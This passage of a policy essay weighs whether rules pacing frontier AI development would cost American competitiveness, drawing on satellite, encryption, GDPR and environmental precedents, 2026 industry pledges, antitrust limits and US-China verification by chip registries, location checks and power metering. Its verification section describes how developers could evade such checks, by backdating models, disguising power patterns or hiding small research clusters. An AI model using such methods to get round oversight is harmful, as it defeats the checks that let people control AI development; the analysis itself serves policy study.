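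One Cambridge team did lose time. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. Federal guidelines required the strictest containment for work with natural human genes, so the group took its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, where contamination ruined it. The Californian company Genentech and its academic partners used chemically synthesised DNA, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and announced success that September. The guidelines weren't the only reason Gilbert's team lost, and Gilbert still did well as a co-founder of Biogen. But if a few months could decide the AI race, this case is a closer parallel than Cambridge's later growth.

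### American satellites after 1999

The best evidence for the objection comes from the satellite industry. Until 1996, the State Department licensed many commercial communications satellite exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern weapons. President Bill Clinton then moved the licensing to the Commerce Department. After two Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed, members of Congress accused the satellites' makers, Hughes and Loral, of helping China improve its missiles during the accident investigations. Congress returned the licensing to the State Department from March 1999. Commerce had a 90-day timeline for reviews, while State had no set timeline and assigned fewer people to them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*.

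Clinton signed the law but objected in his *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act* (1998) that this provision "could hamper the U.S. satellite industry". A month earlier, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had warned senators that the damage would spread to defence. He said the same companies made civilian and military satellites, so if the commercial industry became second-class, the military one would too (USINFO, *Reinsch 9/17 Remarks on Satellite Export Controls*).

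The warnings had a precedent in August 1993, when the United States imposed sanctions on China that blocked satellite exports. Michael Armstrong, who ran Hughes at the time, told senators in July 1998 that China had cancelled two satellites worth about $100 million and given the work to the German company DASA, which also got a follow-on deal that might have been worth more than $1 billion. "China was not hurt, but America was," he said (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *An Industry View of the Satellite Export Licensing Process*, 1999). Armstrong had lobbied for looser rules, but the United States did lose the orders.

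The new rules seemed to have a similar effect within two years. Publicly reported orders for American-made geostationary satellites, the most popular type, fell from 16 in 1998 to 13 by December 2000, while European orders rose from 6 to 16, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). The American share of the combined total fell from 73% to 45%, close to the drop from 75% to 45% that the industry's trade association reported. A Singapore company dropped a $450 million order from Hughes after the State Department objected to a Chinese launch. The Canadian Space Agency gave a $75 million contract to an Italian firm, citing frustration with the restrictions.

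Foreign companies then used the rules as a selling point. The French company Alcatel Space announced a satellite free of ITAR-controlled parts, and The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reported that Alcatel's market share doubled from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. Chinese operators bought only from European and Israeli suppliers after 1999. The article estimated that American manufacturers had lost $2.5 billion to $6 billion in total, partly because they had stopped bidding for contracts that looked likely to cause licensing trouble.

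Few of these losses came from refusals. The State Department denied less than 1% of ITAR licence applications between 2003 and 2006, yet companies reported $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over those years, mainly because of slow processing. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) also found that compliance was significantly more burdensome for smaller suppliers. Boeing's satellite business had 20 people handling licences by late 2000, up from three in 1998. A human sign-off rule for AI could likewise delay developers, even if the approver almost always said yes.

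The industry later recovered without any change in the rules. The official studies compared an American share of 63% in 1996–98 with 41% in 2002–05, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) still used those figures. But *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, showed that the share was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the State Department still administered the rules. Hoffner blamed much of the fall on the collapse of the telecommunications boom, which bankrupted several American satellite companies.

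Hoffner also found that the comparison is flawed because the industry records a satellite's revenue at launch, usually several years after the order. The high share of 1996–98 therefore came mostly from satellites that customers had ordered under the old State Department rules. The count of new orders avoids this problem, and new orders shifted away from American companies soon after the change. But the count covers only two years and a few dozen satellites, and it can't separate the effect of the licensing rules from that of better and cheaper European products.

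How large the loss looks also depends on what it is compared with. By Hoffner's account, the $2.35 billion was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue, because most of its customers were American. In the 2014 survey, 223 organisations said the controls had encouraged foreign rivals to offer ITAR-free products, but only 23 said they had moved production or research abroad. The domestic market probably helped the industry survive long enough to recover.

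The warning was right about lost orders for several years but wrong about lasting decline. The Space Review had predicted that America would lose its lead in experience within a generation. In 2014 the government returned control of most commercial satellite exports to the Commerce Department but kept the ban on selling satellites to China.

The satellite case offers much less evidence on the fourth premise of the objection, that the new leader is more dangerous than the old one. Most of the business went to France and other American allies, so the loss was mainly commercial. But China's DFH-4 satellite also won customers in Nigeria and Venezuela who, according to The Space Review, feared American export policy. The export rule, which was meant to keep technology from China, thus gave it more reason to develop its own.

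### Encryption and the missing $60 billion

In the 1990s the United States also treated strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended reader can understand it. Exporters needed specific approval from the State Department, and the National Academies said this process could be slow and cumbersome for sellers and their foreign customers. Companies generally sold products with weaker encryption abroad.

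In January 1996 a study sponsored by 13 large American companies, including IBM and AT&T, forecast that the encryption controls would cost American companies up to 30% of the $200 billion in computer system sales expected in 2000, or $60 billion. The San Francisco Examiner reported the forecast in a brief, which DRG (1996) reproduces under the title *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*. CCIA, a computer industry association, added that the policy would stimulate foreign competitors and move jobs offshore.

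Foreign competitors did appear. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. But an article by FEE, a free-market foundation, reported that American companies still held 70% of the world software market and that their industry was growing two and a half times as fast as other American industries. The same article repeated the $60 billion warning. It said American firms had won only a small part of the market for encryption software, which is a real loss but much smaller than the one in the warning.

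Nobody could test the forecast properly, because the government relaxed the encryption controls in January 2000, the year it covered. *Encryption Technology* (Congressional Research Service, 2001) reported that the new policy seemed to satisfy the industry. The episode is poor evidence for large losses, but it is good evidence that rivals will fill a gap faster in software than in satellites, since writing a program doesn't require a factory.

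Forecasts of lost competitiveness also tend to count lost export sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that this overstates the cost to a country, because the people and money behind those sales usually go on to produce something else. It put the direct economic cost of American export controls at between $500 million and $14 billion. For AI, counting lost sales could instead understate the harm, because a developer that loses no sales could still lose months of research.

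### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to get people's permission for many uses of their data and to let them see, correct and delete it. Critics had widely predicted that it would make European technology companies less competitive, according to *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) by ITIF, a think tank that often opposes such rules. Within six months of the GDPR taking effect, ITIF said the prediction had been confirmed.

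Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation affected investment in young technology companies by comparing Europe with the United States and the rest of the world. Figures published by DCI, a research institute that supported the work, show 26.1% fewer deals a month in the EU and 33.8% less money per deal. Together these imply that total investment fell by about half. In the published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, the effects are strongest for newer companies, those that depend on data and those that sell to consumers. The law's enactment in 2016 had much less effect than its start in 2018, so investors seem to have reacted mainly once it began to apply.

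This evidence is careful, but it measures Europe against other places, so an unrelated boom in American investment in 2018 would make Europe's loss look larger. DCI also said that the long-run effect was unclear. Later work suggests that some of the change lasted. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead a group of investors in a European company or to fund one alone.

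The best-known evidence on apps is weaker. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. Their model of the market implied that the law would eventually cut consumers' gains from apps by about a third. But researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group, such as apps that the law didn't affect. They thought that it had probably overestimated how many apps left because of GDPR, and that other changes around the same time might explain more.

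Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that Europe lost out to anyone. The law covers any developer that offers an app to people in the EU, so American and Chinese apps could disappear for the same reason as European ones. That would hurt users, although NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* also reports that the remaining apps became less intrusive. The investment results are much more relevant to the competitiveness objection because they concern where new companies get money.

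### The wider evidence from environmental rules

Single cases can be picked for effect, but environmental regulation has a much larger literature, in which economists have spent decades comparing regulated plants, industries and countries with similar ones that faced looser rules. In the main review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that such rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where companies build plants. The harm is clearest in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and it is small compared with general trends in production.

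In a 2015 study of trade among 42 countries, Sato and Dechezleprêtre found that when the gap in energy prices between two countries' industries widened by 10%, imports rose by only 0.2%. Michael Greenstone's 2002 study of American air pollution rules found a much larger effect within one country. Over 15 years, counties under strict rules lost about 590,000 manufacturing jobs relative to other counties. Some of those jobs may have moved to the other counties, in which case the country as a whole lost fewer.

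According to the review, strict rules led companies to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits didn't appear large enough to cover the companies' costs. *Exposing myths about green regulations*, an earlier summary by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014), called the rules' effect on international competitiveness marginal.

Research on the EU's carbon market, where companies must hold permits for their emissions, also found little economic harm. The market cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and its effect on companies' economic results was either insignificant or positive. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* concluded that fears for European industry had probably been exaggerated. However, companies received many of their permits free in those years, and the price was often low, so a much stricter rule might have done more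 harm.

### When the fear came true

The cases differ in whether foreign rivals faced the same rule and whether regulated companies had another way to do business.

| Case | Did foreign rivals face the rule? | What could regulated companies do instead? | Did the fear come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs before 1987 | Mostly not | Use other gases in sprays | Partly |
| CFCs after 1987 | Yes, in nearly every major producer country | Sell replacements | No |
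| Car emissions | Yes, on cars sold in America | Fit converters or redesign engines | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Many countries had similar guidelines | Use safer laboratories or synthetic DNA | Not for the industry, perhaps for one team |
| Stem cells | Only in some countries | Find private or state money | For several years |
| Satellites | No | Wait for a licence | Yes, for several years |
| Encryption | No | Sell weaker products abroad | Partly |
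| GDPR | Only in Europe | Collect less data | Probably, for new companies |

The first condition explains most of the pattern. American producers lost little when a rule also covered their foreign competitors, either through an agreement between governments or because it applied to everything sold in a large market. The CFC case is especially useful evidence because the rule changed from national to international while the product and the companies stayed the same.

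A workable alternative also helped companies stay competitive, but only when it let them keep serving the same customers. Americans still wanted cars with catalytic converters. Satellite buyers, however, could turn to European satellites instead, which made the American loss worse.

GDPR complicates the first condition. It covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, yet investment seems to have moved away from Europe. This is probably because a new European company does most of its early business under the law, while an American one can grow at home first. Large companies can also spread the cost of compliance over many more customers. Applying a rule to every seller therefore protects domestic companies only if foreign ones need that market while they are growing.

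The satellite and Cambridge cases suggest that predictability matters as well. Biogen knew what the city required before it built its laboratory. A satellite customer didn't know how long the State Department would take. The State Department claimed in 2000 that complicated licences took 50 days on average, the trade association said 100, and a typical contract required a 90-day turnaround. Two cases can't prove much, but they favour a fixed waiting period over an approval with no deadline.

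By these tests, a limit on successor training that bound only American developers would look more like the satellite rules than the car standards. Chinese developers could continue and sell their models to the same foreign customers. But American developers would have a better alternative than satellite makers did, because researchers could keep using their previous model during a wait.

### Rules that governments put off

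Some warnings go untested because lawmakers delay the rules before they apply. The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in August 2026. Industry groups and several governments argued that the duties would hold Europe back, and the technical standards that companies needed were also late. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a wider drive to make Europe more competitive. The change took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

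Nobody will know how European companies would have fared under the original timetable. This is a problem for the whole comparison, which covers only rules that were adopted. Governments are more likely to adopt rules they expect to be affordable, so the comparison may leave out ruinous ones. It also leaves out rules that would have been harmless but that lobbying stopped. Governments also soften rules already in force, as Congress did for carmakers, so the outcomes are often those of a weaker rule than the one in the forecast.

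The forecasts are also biased, since most came from companies that wanted a looser rule and had an incentive to predict severe harm. The harm from a restriction may be easier to measure than the accidents it prevented. Some restrictions could also appear to have worked because cheating was hidden, as it was for about 17 years under the biological weapons ban.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is that nobody expected satellites, cars or refrigerants to speed up their own development. A French satellite didn't help Alcatel design the next one faster, so American companies could win back their customers a decade later. If two AI developers are two months apart and AI doubles the speed of research for both, the gap is still two months, but it now contains four months' worth of research at the old speed. If AI made research ten times as fast, the gap would contain 20 months' worth.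 A lost AI lead might therefore matter before anyone could win it back.

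## Can rival companies be held to the same rule?

Past rules did little harm to companies whose competitors had to follow them too. Congress could hold all American AI developers to the same rule, but it has much less power over Chinese ones. Suppose company A is 60 days ahead of its American rival B and 180 days ahead of a Chinese developer. A's previous model made research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and its new model makes it four times as fast. If A keeps using the previous model for research for 60 days before switching to the new one, it loses 30 days. The table shows A's lead when each rival finishes an equally good model.

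| Who waits 60 days | A's lead over B | A's lead over the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 days | 180 days |
| Only A, voluntarily | 30 days | 150 days |
| Every American developer, by law | 60 days | 150 days |
| Every developer in both countries | 60 days | 180 days |

When A waits voluntarily, both rivals gain on it. A law covering every American developer restores A's lead over B, because B also has to wait when its own model is ready. The Chinese developer still gains 30 days. The law removes the more serious loss for A, since 30 days is half of A's lead over B and only a sixth of its lead over the Chinese developer.

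### From a promise to pause to a 14-day wait

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, once barred the company from training any model until it could be sure beforehand that its safeguards would be good enough, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, in effect applied the competitiveness objection to his own company, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The new policy promised transparency and said Anthropic would match its rivals' safety efforts.

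In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. Nolan thought such an agreement unlikely when three of the main companies were preparing to go public. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's statement a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. Even a law that stopped every American developer would not have met the condition, because the agreement had to cover several countries.

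In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait after each frontier model and delayed its next one, and neither step depends on rivals. They are far smaller than the promise it dropped in February, and Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Amodei believes that small steps by one company can spread. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. One of the practices he proposed spread within days in September, when OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators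 in. But hosting an evaluator is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than going a month without its best model, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a long wait.

### The employees' letter

By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated research could push AI capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They accepted much of the competitiveness objection, but treated it as a reason for a shared rule.

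Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories had different views. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not become excessive. The letter asked only for the ability to slow down, which made it easier for people with different views to sign.

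The companies were less united than their staff. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international standards body for new models, and Altman and Musk had endorsed the idea.

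### Amodei's three steps and the White House Accord

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) set out three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting others watch is not slowing down, and that any real slowdown in the plan still depended on other people.

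Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman went further, promising to admit evaluators and saying that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly backed the milder White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September. It is voluntary, and each company promises four things:

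- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports

The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. None of the four promises limits how fast a company develops AI or what it does with a new model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

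Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that every major American laboratory had committed to such controls. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Turning the Accord into law would put the same duties on every American developer, but those duties would concern audits and would not limit the pace of AI development.

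### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

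Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say in their essay where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and developers could compare their scores if they all used the same text and none had trained on it. But it mostly reflects pretraining, while a growing share of progress comes from the specialised training that follows. A limit on perplexity alone could miss much of that progress, which may be why OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests.

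The plan also marks a change in OpenAI's position. In June it proposed that the role of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, should be to evaluate the most capable models, "not to approve or block deployments", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In September it proposed international technical standards that governments could choose to adopt, and said they were not meant as a licensing system, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). If developers must now prove their safeguards before passing a threshold, someone has to be able to reject the proof, and it is hard to see how that differs from approval.

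By December 2026, the main developers had made these public promises:

| Company | Promises | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a 14-day wait, a delay to its next model and the Accord's controls | Anthropic can end the wait, and decides when the delay is over |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, no fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and the Accord's controls | The level, checker and penalty for the shared limits it proposes |
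| Google | The Accord's controls; Hassabis supported Amodei's plan | The Accord sets no limit on pace |
| Meta | The Accord's controls | The Accord sets no limit on pace |
| xAI | The Accord's controls; Musk supported Amodei's plan | The Accord sets no limit on pace |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Any shared rule needs someone who can tell whether each company obeys it. Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would have a desk, a badge, a company computer and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but Amodei wrote that it could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

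An evaluator enforcing a waiting period would need to know which model ran each research job and what the job was for. The job's purpose is harder to establish. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait, and Tech Trenches noted that the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could count as either. An evaluator could check a sample of disputed jobs, but only with access to the internal records.

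Companies have been reluctant to give that much access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in but says they have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment support this.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but an invited embedded evaluator can only publish a complaint or leave. His November proposal would close some of that gap by making evaluators compulsory for every frontier company and allowing regulators to block a training run, a release or internal use.

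### Why competitors can't simply agree

If the leading companies all want to slow down, they could in principle sign a contract to do so. But the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products could easily count as one. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and according to Infobae, he wants the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that competitors can discuss them.

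The closest precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting guilt. A safety motive might not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price, although the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

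Each company can slow down on its own, but rivals that agree on a date, a capability limit or the length of a wait risk violating antitrust law. Congress could exempt such agreements, or companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, although its answer would not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence.

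An antitrust exemption is risky because executives who meet to discuss the pace of research could also discuss prices or customers. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring an official to attend the meetings and limiting the exemption to discussions of safety and pace. A statutory waiting period avoids the problem because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Companies also don't need an exemption to lobby together for such a law, because antitrust rules allow it.

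### Bills in Congress

The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the government has comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams (2026). No American company would gain on another during the pause. But the United States could lose a lot of ground to foreign developers, because the pause would last until lawmakers agreed on the rules. A year-long pause could erase an American lead of six to 12 months if Chinese developers kept going, though they would have no new American models to learn from.

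Amodei's waiting period was still an outline at the end of November. He wants it to cover only frontier companies and to apply to models much more capable than their predecessors. Lawmakers would have to define "much more capable" carefully, or a company could split one large improvement into several small ones that each avoid the wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a waiting period would help, because small gains would then add up.

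Amodei's fifth principle is to pace the frontier as a whole, and for this he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Regulators would block models that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei does not propose specific ones.

Anthropic's lobbying has not matched these ideas so far. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on X that the company had supported "exactly one federal bill", which Common Dreams identified as an industry draft from October. The draft would override some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to the next strong bill in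 Congress will help show whether he keeps that promise and whether Bullock is right.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. State laws may be a quicker way to bind rival companies, since a state can regulate any developer that does business there. Amodei's federal minimum would still allow such laws, while OpenAI's June blueprint would have overridden state laws on the same risks.

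### Rules that shut out challengers

Critics suspect that leading companies want regulation because it would protect them. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a personal blog post, similarly argues that a pause would be convenient for a company that already earns billions of dollars and would keep earning them.

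A fixed testing cost does weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If testing costs $25 million a year, as Alexander assumed, it adds a tenth of a percent to a $25 billion budget but 5% to a $500 million one. Anthropic proposes exempting smaller developers. The framework it published in June would cover only companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This would protect start-ups, but a challenger would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

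A waiting period is less open to this complaint than testing or paperwork, because what a company mainly loses is research time. The loss is greater when the new model is a bigger improvement on the last one, and it doesn't depend on how many lawyers the company can afford. A law that barred only the developer from using a new model in research could even help challengers, since American rivals could use the model after its release while the developer waited.

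Some critics fear that the companies will win rules that are too weak. Common Dreams quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warning of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies proceed dangerously with official approval. Bullock's account of the October draft fits this fear much better than the fear that rules will shut out newcomers, because a law that rarely lets the government block a model doesn't hurt newcomers either. The Accord's standards meetings raise a similar concern because the companies themselves will decide what counts as good practice.

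### When the regulator fails

Le Pogam, the start-up founder who criticised Amodei's essay, called the regulator its single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he argued that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but never asks who would make sure the officials with the power to shut it down behave properly.

Regulators can be too weak. thezvi doubts that anyone can write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game, and says Anthropic already prepares one safety document for California's law alongside the policy it actually uses. Westover and Sheffield think regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become.

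A fixed waiting period depends less on the regulator's competence. The minimum wait applies even if the agency does nothing, and unless the law allows waivers, officials who sympathise with a company can at most refuse to extend it. But a rule simple enough to work under a weak agency may also achieve less. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

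Officials could also abuse the power to extend a wait. The Defense Department's blacklisting of Anthropic suggests that an administration might extend the wait for a company it disfavoured while rivals moved ahead. That would recreate the disadvantage against domestic rivals that the law was meant to remove. Congress could limit the number of extensions, require the agency to publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court. Amodei also wants to preserve existing liability law, so a company that obeyed a poor regulator could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness.

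### Restricting only the leader

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a rule that would restrict only the leading company. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, he suggested that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else has access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that no company could gain a dangerous amount of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for frontier research while threatening to sabotage others who tried to do the same.

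The proposal addresses the suspicion that leaders want rules to protect their position, since the leader would give up its advantage to its competitors. But it would slow the frontier without stopping it. In the earlier example, A would keep working at twice the unaided speed with its old model, while B worked at four times the unaided speed with A's new model. B would catch up after 60 days. Until then, the frontier would advance half as fast as with no rule. B could then overtake A and become the restricted company.

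The rule would also bring the leading companies closer together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rivals are close takes fewer precautions. Companies might also avoid the top rank by not releasing their best models, so outsiders would have to rank unreleased models too. Anthropic kept three of its best models unreleased in 2026. If "everyone else" included Chinese developers, the rule would give them access to the leader's best model while the leader held back. Limiting access to companies under the same law would avoid that.

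Howard wants to open up AI that improves itself, not slow it down, and he meant the proposal as a test for people who say they do want to slow it down. During each 14-day wait, Anthropic meets half of that test, because it stops using its newest model for research on future ones but doesn't have to give its rivals access.

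## Could the United States and China check each other's compliance?

Congress can't bind a developer in Beijing, so limiting both countries would require an agreement between their governments. Sam Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that such a deal was "like a one-page document", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. Even if the agreement were that short, each government would want to know that the other was keeping it, and automated research is harder to check than most things that treaties have limited.

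### What inspectors would look for

A cap on the size of training runs limits something physical, because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. On those assumptions, a developer that wanted to finish in 90 days would need:

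| Size of the training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | about 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | about 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | about 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The largest of these runs uses as much power as about 37,000 American homes, while the hardware for the smallest would fit in one room. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in three years.

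Breaking a rule about who directs the research leaves far fewer traces. A data centre draws the same power whether a person or an AI system designed the model it is training, and much of the research happens before the large training run starts. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of computing for their project on supervising stronger models. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about a dozen chips for a month.

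To check a waiting period, an inspector would need to know when the wait began and what each research job was for. A developer could cheat by claiming it had finished the model weeks earlier than it did. Human sign-off is even harder to check because staff can write the paperwork afterwards.

Anthropic warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, meaning that it would be hard even to detect a violation, which is easier than verifying compliance. It added that the inputs have many other uses and that whoever carries on while others pause "could inherit the lead". The comparison with silos is too pessimistic for the largest runs, which need sites that satellites can photograph. It is fair for small runs, and it may understate how hard it would be to detect research.

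### Counting chips and measuring power

Each advanced chip would be registered with an identity number at the factory. Its owner would report its location, and inspectors would visit some sites to compare the chips with the register. Location checks can reduce the number of visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Neither the message nor the reply can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

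These measures can show that nobody has gathered registered chips into a large secret cluster, but not what the chips are computing. They also miss unregistered chips, including any that Huawei makes, unless China lets inspectors count them as they leave the factory. Goldstein thinks no one could enforce a pause without monitoring the chip supply.

Each country can photograph the other's data centers by satellite without its consent. The images show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, which is enough to identify a site that draws tens of megawatts. Electricity meters inside the site could help show whether its chips are training a model, because the power use of thousands of chips training one model tends to rise and fall together, while that of chips answering customers' questions doesn't. But a developer could disguise that pattern, and neither method would reveal a dozen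 chips doing research.

### Records on the chips

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how chips had been used. During training, each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips. The developer would have to hand over a record of the training run that produced them, and the inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the weights matched.

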